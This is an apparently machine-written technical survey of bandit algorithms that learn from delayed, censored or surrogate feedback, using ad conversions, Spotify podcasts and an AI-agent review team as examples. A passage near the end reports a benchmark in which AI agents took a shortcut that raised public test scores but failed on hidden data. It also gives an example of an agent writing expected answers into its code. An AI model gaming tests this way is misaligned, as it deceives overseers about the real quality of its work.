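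Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, studied conversions that came up to a month after the advertisement. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* cites Chapelle's findings that 35% of conversions came within an hour and 13% took more than two weeks. In a later dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions came within the first day, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). An advertiser can wait 30 days before using a click, but will then be learning from stale data. Counting every click that has not yet led to a conversion as a failure avoids the wait but underestimates all the newer advertisements.

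### How much silence tells the learner

Chapelle fitted two models together. One predicts whether a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other predicts how long the purchase will take if it comes. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, give the delay model as an exponential distribution with density λ exp(−λd), where d is the delay and 1/λ is its average. If a click leads to a purchase with probability p, a click that is still silent after time e will do so with probability

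p exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p exp(−λe)).

Suppose one click in ten leads to a purchase, after five days on average. After one day without a purchase, the probability that the click will still lead to one has fallen only from 10% to 8.3%. After 15 days it is about 0.6%, so the advertiser can safely treat the click as a failure.

Ktena and colleagues worked on video advertisements at Twitter, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could hurt its performance. Their system therefore immediately adds every advertisement to the training data as a failure, then adds it again as a success if the user clicks. If 20 of 100 advertisements eventually get a click, the data contain 100 failures and 20 successes, so the apparent click rate b is 20/120, or 16.7%. The formula b / (1 − b) recovers the true 20% without a model of the delay. It still underestimates the click rate of a new advertisement,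 because most of its clicks have yet to arrive.

In a live test by Ktena and colleagues, the best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than uncorrected training. Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data, but several others did better with a neural network on Twitter's data.

### Correcting the count

A bandit algorithm needs a similar correction for each arm. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* assumes that the delay distribution is known and the same for all arms, so the algorithm has to learn only the conversion rates. The paper treats an uncensored version of the problem, in which the algorithm eventually observes every conversion, and a censored version, in which it observes only those that arrive within a fixed window of m choices.

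Let τ_a be the probability that a conversion, if there is one, arrives within a choices. A choice made a choices ago then counts as a fraction τ_a of an observation, and the estimate is

conversions received / (sum of τ_a over the arm's past choices).

In the censored version, the fraction stops growing at τ_m when the window closes.

The same method works for a review team whose experts report only faults. Suppose 90% of fault reports arrive within ten days of a run and 25% arrive within two days. One agent version has had 100 runs, of which 60 are ten days old and 40 are two days old. The effective number of runs is 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.25 = 64. If the team has received 16 reports, the estimated fault rate is 16/64 = 25%, rather than the 16% it would get by dividing by all 100 runs.

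The paper's UCB algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to this estimate. The margin is the usual one for 64 results multiplied by √(100/64) = 1.25, which makes it as wide as the margin for only 41 complete verdicts. This is too cautious here, because the estimate's standard error is about 5.6 percentage points, close to the 5.4 that 64 complete verdicts would give. The paper's algorithm based on KL-UCB, a form of UCB with narrower margins for rare events, is the better choice when conversion rates are low.

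The paper's simulations ran for 10,000 choices, with a mean delay of 500 and a window of 1,000. They compared the corrected algorithms with a policy that ignores each choice until its window has closed. This policy also avoids the bias, but it has no data for the first 1,000 choices, a tenth of the run.

The correction depends on an accurate delay distribution. If just 70% of fault reports arrive within ten days, the effective count in the example is 52 and the estimate should be 31%. An error like this has little effect when the team compares versions whose runs are equally old, because it shifts all the estimates in the same direction. It matters more when the team compares an established version with a new one.

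*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) removed the need to know the delay distribution. Its algorithm ignores conversions that arrive after the window and estimates the conversion rate multiplied by τ_m, the unknown share of conversions that arrive in time. If τ_m is 0.9, fault rates of 20% and 10% appear as 18% and 9%, so the versions stay in the right order. The algorithm widens its margins of error to allow for recent choices whose windows are still open.

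A longer window catches more conversions but makes these margins wider. If the team knows the mean delay, it can catch at least half the conversions by setting the window to twice that delay. Vernade and colleagues proved that some loss from censoring is unavoidable, because worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(KT/τ_m). If half the conversions miss the window, this lower bound is about 1.4 times what it would be if none did.

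The method also assumes that every arm has the same delay distribution. If experts report only 50% of version A's faults in time but 90% of version B's, true fault rates of 20% for A and 15% for B can appear as 10% and 13.5%, making A look better than B when it is worse.

An explicit "pass" removes the ambiguity. If passes came back as quickly as faults, the team in the example would expect 64 verdicts, including 16 faults, and could calculate the 25% fault rate without a delay distribution. A review team can usually arrange this by asking the expert to record a verdict on every run.

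### When only the total arrives

Sometimes an outcome arrives with no record of which choice produced it. A shop may know that it sold 40 items today but not which advertisements led to the sales. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*. In their setting, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in each round, at the end of that round.

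The solution is to use one arm for a long stretch, so that most of the results that arrive during it come from that arm. Suppose the mean delay is 50 runs and a team runs version A 1,000 times in a row, right after version B. On average, about 50 of B's results arrive during A's stretch, and about 50 of A's arrive after it. If A passes 60% of the time and B 50%, this swap lowers A's count by about 50 × 0.1 = 5 passes, which reduces its measured pass rate by only half a percentage point.

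The algorithm, ODAF, repeats four steps:

1. Run each surviving version in one long stretch.
2. Average everything that arrives during that version's stretches, and drop any version that trails the best by more than a set tolerance.
3. Halve the tolerance, which makes the next stretches longer.
4. Run one of the survivors for a while and ignore what arrives, so that results from dropped versions do not contaminate the next round.

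ODAF requires the mean delay, or an upper limit on it, as input. Its worst-case regret is proportional to √(KT ln K) plus K times the mean delay times ln T. Joulani and colleagues' bound for labelled results is about the same, apart from the logarithms. If the maximum delay is known and not too large, the ln T factor in ODAF's bound disappears.

Pike-Burke and colleagues tested the algorithm on two arms with success rates of 50% and 60% over 250,000 choices. Its regret settled at a constant multiple of that of Joulani and colleagues' storage method, which uses the labels. But the constants can be large. When delays were exponential with a mean of 50, one variant, which used the variance of the delay, had only just dropped the worse arm by the end.

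A team with 5,000 runs and a delay of 300 runs would have too few runs for this method. Each stretch would have to be much longer than 300 runs, and a single stretch of 1,000 for each of five versions would use all 5,000. Keeping the run number with each verdict avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

### When early verdicts mislead

Even explicit verdicts can be misleading if their delay depends on the result, as the earlier example of fast passes and slow failures showed. If the delays follow the same pattern for every version, the versions may still be ranked correctly. For example, if passes arrive after one day and failures after six, versions with true success rates of 60% and 50% have observed rates of 73% and 65% on day 12.

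The ranking of versions can be wrong if the bias differs between them. In the table, each version gets ten runs a day. Version B's passes come back before its failures, but version A's failures come back first.

| On day 12 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Passes come back after | 6 days | 1 day |
| Failures come back after | 1 day | 6 days |
| Passes, failures and pending runs | 36, 44, 40 | 55, 30, 35 |
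| Success rate among verdicts received | 45% | 65% |
| Success rate if all pending runs fail | 30% | 46% |
| Success rate if all pending runs pass | 63% | 75% |

If the team kept running both versions equally, the worse one would appear better until about day 28. An algorithm that drops versions permanently could drop the better one before then. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a similar problem with three arms and 60,000 choices. The best arm's successes and the other arms' failures each arrived 5,000 choices late. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best arm, while UCB favoured the worse arms at first and never made up the loss.

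Their algorithm for this case, optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination (OPSE), uses the last two rows of the table. It calculates each version's upper limit as if all pending runs will pass and its lower limit as if they will all fail, then adds the usual margin on each side. It drops a version only if its upper limit is below another version's lower limit. Here the ranges overlap, so both versions stay. As long as the team runs each version ten times a day, the number of pending runs stays constant while the total grows, so the ranges narrow. By day 60, version A's range is less than seven points wide before the margins are added. OPSE had lower regret than UCB in the simulation.

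Because this problem is harder, OPSE's bound for a gap of 10 percentage points depends on how long it takes for 97.5% of verdicts to arrive, rather than on the median delay. Even a small missing share can matter, because the missing verdicts might all be passes for one version and failures for another. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that some dependence on these late verdicts is unavoidable. They constructed pairs of problems that have different best arms but whose early verdicts look identical.

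If a team records dates and every verdict arrives within six days, a simpler option is to compare only runs that are at least six days old. The comparison is fair because all of those runs have their verdicts. The effect on learning is the same as if every verdict took exactly six days. Lancewicki and colleagues' model excludes this option because its results arrive without a date. The option also doesn't work if a few verdicts take months or never arrive.

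### When some verdicts never arrive

Losing verdicts at random only slows learning. But if some results are more likely to go missing than others, it may be impossible to identify the best version.

*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) proves this with a construction like the following. Two versions each return passes on 45% of runs, failures on 45% and nothing on the other 10%. The missing runs are all passes for one version and all failures for the other, so the true success rates are 55% and 45%. The returned verdicts follow the same pattern for both versions, so the team can't tell which is better, however long it waits. Over 5,000 runs, any algorithm can expect to lose at least 250 successes in one of the two cases (the first version is better, or the second is), the same as choosing at random.

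In this example, the missing share equals the gap. If the missing share is smaller than the gap for each of the worse versions, learning is possible but slow. With a gap of 10 points and 5% of verdicts missing, the learning part of Han's bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5)² = 4. Han also proved that a factor of this form is unavoidable in the worst case.

Han's main algorithm, Balanced Historical Optimism, counts every missing verdict as a pass, so a good version still looks good even if none of its verdicts arrive. The algorithm keeps the lowest upper limit it has calculated for each version and spreads its runs evenly among the versions close to the top. It can return to a version that falls behind. Its guarantee holds even if the best version's verdicts never arrive, which largely answers a question that Lancewicki and colleagues had left open, because OPSE's bound also depends on the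 best version's delay. But the proof's constants are 18,473 and 9,264, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a campaign of 5,000 runs.

Counting missing verdicts as passes also suits experts who report only faults, because the algorithm then counts every unreported pass correctly. Han's bound requires only that enough of the worse versions' failures arrive within a reasonable time. In the earlier example with 16 fault reports, the algorithm would first estimate a success rate of 84% and lower it as more reports arrived. That first estimate is less accurate than the corrected estimate of 75%, but it needs no delay distribution.

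A missing verdict can also leave the team less certain about a run than it was before. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and within the team's waiting period experts return 90% of verdicts on successful runs but only 10% of verdicts on failed ones. The team then has verdicts on 82% of runs, and only 1.2% of those runs are failures. Of every 100 runs, 18 have no verdict, and nine of these are failures. The chance that a run without a verdict was a success has therefore fallen from 90% before review to 50%.

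Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures this effect for classifiers trained on late labels. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the labels that the returned and missing labels together remove. In the example, it is about 62%, below the 82% of labels that came back. The share can also be higher than the percentage of labels returned. If only failed runs went unanswered, a missing label would show that a run had failed as reliably as a returned one.

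Gaikwad also considers paying to get some labels immediately. If a fraction q of n labels arrives in time, paying for B randomly chosen labels raises the effective number from nq to nq + B. A more selective rule favours items whose labels probably won't arrive in time and on which the remaining candidate classifiers disagree.

The simplest way for a review team to estimate success rates is to take a random sample of the runs that have had no verdict and require a verdict on each. In the example, about half the sample would be failures. The team could then estimate that failures among the unanswered runs add nine percentage points to the one point it already knows about, which gives the correct failure rate of 10%. Such a sample would also distinguish the two versions in Han's construction, which more ordinary verdicts would not do.

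### When the delay is the result

In some problems, the learner wants to minimise or maximise the delay itself, such as the time a data packet takes to cross a network or the time a visitor spends on a web page. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, showed that the time elapsed so far then gives the learner information about the outcome. If a packet has been travelling for 40 milliseconds, its total travel time will be at least 40 milliseconds.

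This helps more with costs than with rewards. Suppose three arms have fixed delays of 10, 50 and 200 rounds. If shorter delays are better, the best arm's first result arrives after 10 rounds, and the learner can soon stop using the others. If longer delays are better, the learner can't distinguish the best arm from the second-best until round 50, because neither returns a result before then.

The regret bounds reflect this difference. The extra regret from delay is at most proportional to the best arm's mean delay for costs, and proportional to the second-largest mean delay for rewards. The general bound for delays that depend on the result can be as high as the maximum possible delay.

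The algorithm for costs is a form of successive elimination. To get a lower limit on an arm's cost, it treats each pending result as if it will arrive in the next round. It drops an arm if this limit is above another arm's upper limit or above a guess at the best arm's cost. If it drops every arm, the guess was too low, so it doubles the guess and starts again. A team could use this method to find the fastest agent version, but not the most accurate one.

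### Late results in linear models

The linear models introduced earlier describe each arm by numerical features, so a result from one arm helps predict results from the others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows when sharing information between arms in this way makes delay more harmful.

If delay does not depend on the result, the bound on the extra regret it causes is proportional to the largest mean delay of any arm and does not grow with the number of features. The best earlier bound multiplied the mean delay by the number of features raised to the power 3/2. With 25 features and a mean delay of 300 choices, the delay part of the bound falls from 37,500 to 300, ignoring constants and logarithms.

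If delay depends on the result, the extra regret grows with the square root of the number of features and comes to 1,500 in the same example. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can remove this dependence. With separate arms, the extra regret does not grow with the number of arms.

The difference comes from the missing results. With separate arms, the algorithm can count a missing result as a pass to get an upper limit and as a failure to get a lower one. In a linear model, a pass for one arm may raise the prediction for a second and lower it for a third. No single way of filling in the missing results gives an upper limit for every arm, so the algorithm fills them in separately for each. Errors from many arms can also add up in one prediction. To estimate every arm to within about ε, the algorithm waits until the missing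 share is at most ε divided by the square root of the number of features. For an accuracy of 10 percentage points with 25 features, it waits for 98% of the results.

Linear models also lose the advantage of treating delay as a cost. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) gave an algorithm whose extra regret is of the order of the maximum delay, and Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour later proved that this is the best possible. This limit holds even if the best arm returns its results immediately, because the learner may have to search many arms to find it. When arms are separate, a growing number of pending results shows that an arm is slow and therefore bad. In a linear model, the algorithm may learn about a fast arm by testing slow ones, so a long wait does not count against the arm it is trying to assess.

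## When an early signal can replace waiting: the theory

The methods so far learn nothing about a run until its verdict arrives, but the team often has an early signal within minutes, such as the result of an automatic test. If the team knew how experts usually judge runs with that result, it could learn from the run without waiting six days.

Suppose the team runs two tests on every output, one for whether it works and one for whether it follows the instructions. An output can pass or fail each test, so there are four possible patterns of results.

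| Test pattern | Share of these runs that experts pass | How often the best version produces it | How often each other version produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Only the first passes | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the second passes | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Neither passes | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Overall success rate | | 60% | 50% |

The theory treats each run as a chain from an action (the version) to a state (the pattern, seen at once) to a loss (the verdict, seen late). It assumes that the version affects the verdict only by changing how often each pattern occurs. *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits* (Baghi, 2026) calls this assumption state sufficiency. The tests do not have to be accurate. Experts fail one in ten of the runs that pass both tests, and this is harmless as long as the rate is the same for every version.

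Under this assumption, the team can use verdicts on one version to interpret the tests on all the others. It can score each new run by the expert pass rate for its pattern, and these scores vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1. If the team knew the pass rates exactly, it would need about 165 runs of each version to detect the 10-point gap, compared with 385 using verdicts. Estimating the pass rates from 200 verdicts, pooled across the five versions, would add about 7% to the variance of the comparison.

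### Why the meaning of the signal has to be stable

Esposito and colleagues let each link in the chain from action to state to loss either follow fixed probabilities or change arbitrarily. Only the behavior of the link from state to loss affected the best achievable regret.

| Link from pattern to verdict | Regret rate, without constants and logarithms | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| May change arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) | 1,235 |
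| Stable | √((K + min{S, d})T) | 212 |

The first rate is the same as for a team with no tests. To see why, suppose the best version always produces one pattern and the other versions always produce another. The team then learns nothing from the pattern that it did not already know from its choice of version. If the meaning of the patterns can change arbitrarily, so can the quality of the versions, and the earlier argument with 300-run blocks applies unchanged.

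For the stable case, Esposito and colleagues wrapped an ordinary algorithm for delayed feedback in a procedure called MetaBIO:

1. Run the version that the algorithm names, and look at the test pattern.
2. If at least d verdicts have arrived for that pattern, give the algorithm their average loss at once, lowered slightly to allow for uncertainty.
3. Otherwise, wait for the run's verdict and then give the algorithm the updated average.

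With 300 runs outstanding, at most 2 × 4 × 300 = 2,400 runs have to wait, however long the campaign lasts. The S in the rate comes from errors in the estimated average verdict for each pattern. After n verdicts on a pattern, the error is about 1/√n. Summed over n runs, these errors come to about 2√n. Across S patterns that share T runs, the total is at most 2√(ST). If the number of patterns exceeds the delay, learning their averages loses more than waiting does. A second algorithm therefore ignores the signal until the total delay exceeds roughly ST.

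The figure of 212 leaves out the loss from the start-up period. Esposito and colleagues proved that any algorithm can lose on the order of (d + 1)√S while it learns what the states mean, or about 602 in the running example. Adding this to 212 gives a total of about 800, which is fairer to compare with 1,235. The start-up loss is the larger part of that total until the campaign reaches about 40,000 runs.

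All of these figures allow the versions' test results to change arbitrarily. If nothing changes, the delay loses only the 24 successes calculated earlier, and the tests help mainly by reducing noise.

In simulations with 4 actions, 3 states and delays of 50 to 200 choices, MetaBIO had much lower regret than György and Joulani's exponential weights. With a delay of 100, its advantage shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of 4, it did worse than an algorithm that ignored the signal.

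### When the versions change but the tests do not

If a supplier updates the model behind a version, the test results change on the first day, but every verdict that arrives over the next six days is about the old model.

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied this situation using book recommendation as an example. A book's popularity rises and falls, so the chance that a user downloads it changes, but the chance that someone who has downloaded it will read it stays the same. Their algorithm estimates the chance of a download from a window of recent choices, and the chance that a downloaded book is read from all the results so far.

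An algorithm that ignores the signal has to wait out the delay again after every change. If the changes come as often as the results, it can learn nothing useful. With the signal, the delay adds to the bound only once, by about S(d + 1). Changes still worsen performance, because the estimates can be out of date until the window contains only choices made since the change.

Vernade and colleagues simulated 8,000 choices with three abrupt changes and delays of 100, 500 and 1,000. Their method and a Bayesian variant beat every competitor that was not given the times of the changes. At long delays, even a UCB algorithm that was given those times but did not use the signals had regret that grew in proportion to the number of choices.

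### Crediting every version that could have produced the pattern

MetaBIO credits each result only to the version that ran. Baghi's algorithm, State-Exp3, is a form of exponential weights that spreads each late loss over every version that could have produced the observed pattern. It has to know in advance how often each version produces each pattern. The estimated loss for version a is

loss × (chance that a produces the pattern) / (overall chance of the pattern).

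The overall chance averages over the versions, weighted by the algorithm's current probability of choosing each.

Baghi's worked example has three actions and two states, which could be three versions and the two results of a single test. The overall chance of a failed test is ½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5. The algorithm runs version A, the test fails, and the expert later reports a loss of 1.

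| Version | Chance of being chosen | Chance of failing the test | State-Exp3's estimate | Ordinary estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 2 |
| B | 25% | 40% | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Version B receives an estimate of 0.8 even though it did not run, because it often fails the test too. The estimates are right on average. If experts fail exactly the runs that fail the test, the true average losses of the three versions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The test fails half the time, giving estimates of 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The estimates are all 0 the other half of the time, so their averages equal the true losses.

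The benefit is less noise. For ordinary estimates, the noise grows with the number of actions, K. For the pooled ones, it grows with the effective dimension

v = Σ over states of [ Σ over actions of (chance of choosing a) × (chance that a produces s)² ] / (overall chance of s).

In the example, each state contributes 0.72, so the effective dimension v is 1.44, compared with K = 3. v is 1 if every action produces the same mix of states, and it cannot exceed the number of states. v − 1 measures how much the state reveals about which action produced it. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) had used the same quantity for problems without delay.

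Baghi proved a regret bound of about √V + √(dT), ignoring constants and logarithms, where V is an upper limit on the sum of v − 1 over all rounds. For the test patterns in the first table, √V is about 13, compared with √(KT) ≈ 158 for ordinary estimates. But √(dT) is 1,225, because the bound covers cases where the meaning of the patterns changes over time. Pooling therefore helps little when a team compares five versions, but it matters more with 200 prompts, for which √(KT) would be 1,000.

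Coarser signals can work better than detailed ones. In one of Baghi's simulations, 16 states fell into four hidden groups. Merging the states into those four groups gave a regret of 754, compared with 1,080 with all 16 kept separate and 1,590 with all of them merged into one.

### The funnel experiment

Baghi's largest gains came from a simulated shop with 200 items, where the outcome was a late purchase and customer engagement had six levels, starting at no interest. The effective dimension was only about 2, because the items fell into a few categories and those in the same category attracted similar engagement. Each figure below is the regret over 20,000 choices, averaged over eight runs.

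| Delay | Ordinary estimates | Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm | State-Exp3 | Cut against ordinary estimates | Cut against Zimmert and Seldin's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,577 | 2,959 | 949 | 79.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 4,752 | 3,557 | 1,728 | 63.6% | 51.4% |
| 200 | 5,307 | 4,735 | 3,245 | 38.9% | 31.5% |

As the bound suggests, the gain shrinks at longer delays because pooling does not reduce the delay term. The results also depend on tuning. At a delay of 200, Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm had a regret of 2,808 with a step size chosen after seeing the results, compared with 3,245 for State-Exp3. Choosing State-Exp3's step size the same way cut its regret to 200, but a team running a live campaign can't tune this way.

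All the data were synthetic, and the algorithm knew exactly how often each item led to each level of engagement. A review team would have to estimate these frequencies. It could do so quickly, since test results arrive immediately, but the proof does not cover estimates. The gains were also much smaller, between 12% and 19%, in a 40-action simulation that varied the effective dimension while keeping the task about equally difficult.

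Baghi also tried a simpler rule: find the state with the lowest average loss and pick the action most likely to reach it. A review team following this rule would use the version that most often passes both tests. The rule did best in seven of nine settings. It failed when a decoy action reached the best state most often but the best action reached several good states. Its regret there was about 1,500, compared with 486 for State-Exp3 at a delay of 10, and grew in proportion to the number of choices.

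### The cost of stale information

The team cannot learn from pooling what has changed since the latest verdicts. Baghi measured this change with E, which is found by squaring the largest change in any action's loss during each round's delay and adding up the squares over all rounds. If pass rates moved by 10 percentage points during every six-day wait, E would be 5,000 × 0.1² = 50.

Baghi's lower bound applies even to a learner that receives, free of charge, the exact average loss of every action from d rounds earlier. Its regret can still be on the order of

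√(dE × min{1 + ln J, T/d}),

where J is the number of states whose losses drift independently. With J = 1 this is about 122 in the example. The proof uses the same kind of random blocks as before, and even perfect knowledge of one block does not help the learner predict the next. If losses do not drift, E is zero and so is this part of the bound.

An early signal can also be wrong at first and improve later. An advertiser may raise its estimate of the chance of a sale when a user clicks and again when the user fills in a form, then lower it if the user leaves. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) studies a setting where each new observation replaces the previous one. Its regret bound is √(KT + Λ), ignoring logarithms, where Λ is the sum, over all rounds, of the errors in provisional results that have not yet been corrected.

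With no early information, Λ is simply the total delay, D. If provisional scores had an average error of 0.2, measured across all versions together, the delay part would fall from 1,225 to √(0.2 × 1.5 million) ≈ 548. If nobody ever corrected the errors, their total would be added directly to the regret, outside the square root. The theorem requires at least 256Kd⁴ choices, about 10 trillion in the running example, so the square-root formula is only a guide to how accuracy and delay trade off. (The section on Spotify covers several noisy signals that arrive over time.)

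### When a version passes the tests by a shortcut

State sufficiency fails if the same test results imply different expert approval rates for different versions. Suppose there is one test. Version A passes it only by doing the task, while half of version B's passes come from a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into its code. Experts approve 90% of the runs that pass honestly, none of those that pass by a shortcut, and 10% of those that fail.

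| Per 100 runs | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test honestly | 60 | 40 |
| Pass the test by a shortcut | 0 | 40 |
| Fail the test | 40 | 20 |
| Experts pass | 54 + 4 = 58 | 36 + 2 = 38 |
| Success rate predicted from pooled verdicts | 43% | 53% |

If the team runs both versions equally often, experts pass 90 of the 140 runs that pass the test, or 64%. Applying that rate to both versions makes the worse one, B, look better. More verdicts do not correct this error, because although the pooled rate falls towards 45% as the team shifts its runs to B, it stays well above the 10% rate for runs that fail the test. B therefore still looks better, since it passes more tests.

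*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found large differences of this kind between agents. Seven agents worked on three machine-learning tasks in which an optional shortcut raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. The share of runs that used the shortcut ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding runs in which Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments, its rate was 46.8%. An instruction not to use shortcuts lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24 percentage points but had much less effect on average. The prompt can therefore affect how reliably a high public score indicates good performance on hidden data.

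Evidence from software is less clear. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written patches, most of which had passed automatic tests. They would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human-written ones. A high rejection rate alone does not violate state sufficiency, which only requires the rate to be the same for every model. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), the unadjusted rate ranged from half to two-thirds across models. With only 30 to 63 patches per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

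Failing a test was more informative than passing one. In a small check of failed patches, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. A team could probably treat a failed test as a final verdict and have its experts review only the runs that pass.

Small violations of the assumption that the action affects the reward only through the signal may do no harm. Vernade and colleagues made the signal pure noise in a fraction of rounds and let the reward in those rounds depend directly on the action. When the fraction was 10%, their method still did as well as UCB. At 30%, it failed in a case where the direct effect made the other action better, by 56% to 52%.

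A team can check the assumption by comparing expert pass rates between versions for runs with the same test pattern. In the shortcut example, these rates are 90% and 45%, and about 15 verdicts on each version would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% would take about 680 verdicts on each version.

If the check fails, the team can treat each combination of version and pattern as a separate state. That gives 20 states instead of four and raises the start-up loss to 301 × √20 ≈ 1,346. This is more than the worst-case loss from ignoring the tests, so the theory guarantees no gain from using them over 5,000 runs. The team would also have to learn what the tests mean from scratch for each new version. The same check is worth making for a model judge's scores, and a later section covers the errors in those scores.

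### Keeping the verdict as the target

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the early signal only to decide which final outcomes to pay for. For each run, the algorithm predicts the verdict from the signal and chooses a probability ρ of asking the expert. It then records

prediction + (verdict − prediction) / ρ

if the expert reviews the run, and just the prediction otherwise.

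The recorded value is correct on average even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the algorithm predicts 0.64 for one of version B's shortcuts and sends it to the expert with probability 25%. If the expert reviews it and fails it, the recorded value is 0.64 − 0.64/0.25 = −1.92. If the expert doesn't review it, the recorded value is 0.64. The average is 0.25 × (−1.92) + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0, which is the true value of the run.

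A poor prediction still makes the estimates noisier, so the algorithm requests more reviews when the run matters to the comparison between versions and when the signal leaves the verdict uncertain. A signal can help decide when to request a review even if it does not show which action is better. Lee and Kosorok constructed a two-action problem in which the signal shows only whether the outcome will be informative. A learner that sees the signal before deciding whether to request the outcome can keep its total regret bounded, while one that has to decide beforehand can incur regret on the order of T/B, where B is the number of outcomes it can request.

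For N candidate rules for choosing actions, their general regret bound is proportional to √(KT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)), up to logarithmic factors. If the team reviews B = 500 of its T = 5,000 runs, the last factor is 4.2. Reviewing every run would lower it to 2, so reviewing only a tenth of them roughly doubles the bound. However, the model assumes that a verdict arrives as soon as the learner asks for it, so the guarantee does not cover a team whose experts take six days to reply.

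## Podcast recommendation at Spotify: learning before the 60-day outcome

Spotify has to decide which newly released podcasts to recommend, and it judges a recommendation by how often the listener returns to the show over 60 days. In most of the theory above, one early signal appears right after a choice and the final result comes much later, but here new evidence arrives every day. Someone who came back on four of the first six days will probably return more often over the 60 days than someone who didn't return in that time, so the final result becomes easier to predict long before day 60.

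In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) called this progressive feedback and built a bandit algorithm that uses it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a regret bound and a live test in a longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*.

### Why not wait, or count clicks?

Each arm is a show. A user discovers a show by listening to it for the first time, and the reward is the number of days on which the user returns to it over the next 59 days. In Spotify's data, a quarter of shows averaged fewer than 2.6 days and a quarter averaged more than 4.6. Genre is little help in predicting a show's average, because shows within a category differ much more than the categories do.

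If Spotify waited for complete records, it would learn nothing about a new show for two months, no matter how many people it recommended the show to. Clicks arrive immediately, but they measure whether people try a show rather than whether they keep listening. First-day listening is no use either, because everyone who discovers a show listens on that day by definition.

### Predicting the final result from a partial record

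The impatient bandit treats each listener's record as a list of daily ones and zeros, and each show as a hidden list of daily averages. It estimates three things from past shows with complete records:

- the average list across shows
- how shows differ from one another, including whether shows with many returns on day 3 also tend to have many on day 40
- how listeners to the same show differ from one another

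The first two give a Gaussian prior for a new show, and the third gives the noise. Averages over many listeners are nearly normally distributed, even though the individual ones and zeros are not.

To see how the update works, suppose there are two signals, a listener's return days in the first week and over the whole period. Across past shows, the first-week average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The whole-period average has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, roughly as in Spotify's data. If the correlation between the two averages is 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.36. Individual listeners vary far more, with standard deviations of 1.5 days for the first week and 6 days for the whole period, and a correlation of 0.6 between the two.

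A new show has 100 listeners who have finished their first week, with an average of 1.4 return days. The noise variance of that average is 1.5²/100 = 0.0225, so the prediction for the show's final average becomes

3.5 + 0.36/(0.09 + 0.0225) × (1.4 − 1) = 4.78 days.

The variance of the prediction falls from 2.25 to 2.25 − 0.36²/0.1125 ≈ 1.10.

| Data on the new show | Predicted final average | Standard deviation |
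|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 days | 1.5 |
| First week of 100 listeners, averaging 1.4 days | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| First week of unlimited listeners, averaging 1.4 days | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Complete records of the 100 listeners, averaging 4.2 days | 4.1 | 0.56 |

In the first week, data from more listeners cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.9, because shows with equally good first weeks still end up with different totals. Once the complete records are in, one more day in the first-week average would raise the prediction by only 0.07 days, compared with 0.85 for one more day in the final average.

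Thompson sampling takes the remaining uncertainty into account when choosing a show. If the only alternative to this show were one nobody had tried, the untried show would still get about 24% of the recommendations.

The real model repeats this update every day with all the daily signals. McDonald and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited listeners, eight days of data would explain half of the variance between shows and a month would explain 95%.

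The method needs data on many similar past items. With 200 past shows, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.85. A review team with only five past agent versions would get an interval from −0.3 to 0.99 for the same correlation, so it could not tell whether its early signal predicts the later outcome.

### What the early records are worth

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the early signals with mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Their "value of progressive feedback" is the mutual information between a show's true average reward and the partial records, given the complete records already in. For normal distributions, this is the logarithm of a ratio:

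ln(standard deviation without the partial records / standard deviation with them).

In the example, this value is ln(1.5/1.05) ≈ 0.36. It would be zero if the first week were uninformative. The definition assumes that every past user had tried the show, so the value depends only on the signals, not on what the algorithm recommended. A company can therefore estimate it from old data and compare possible signals before running the algorithm.

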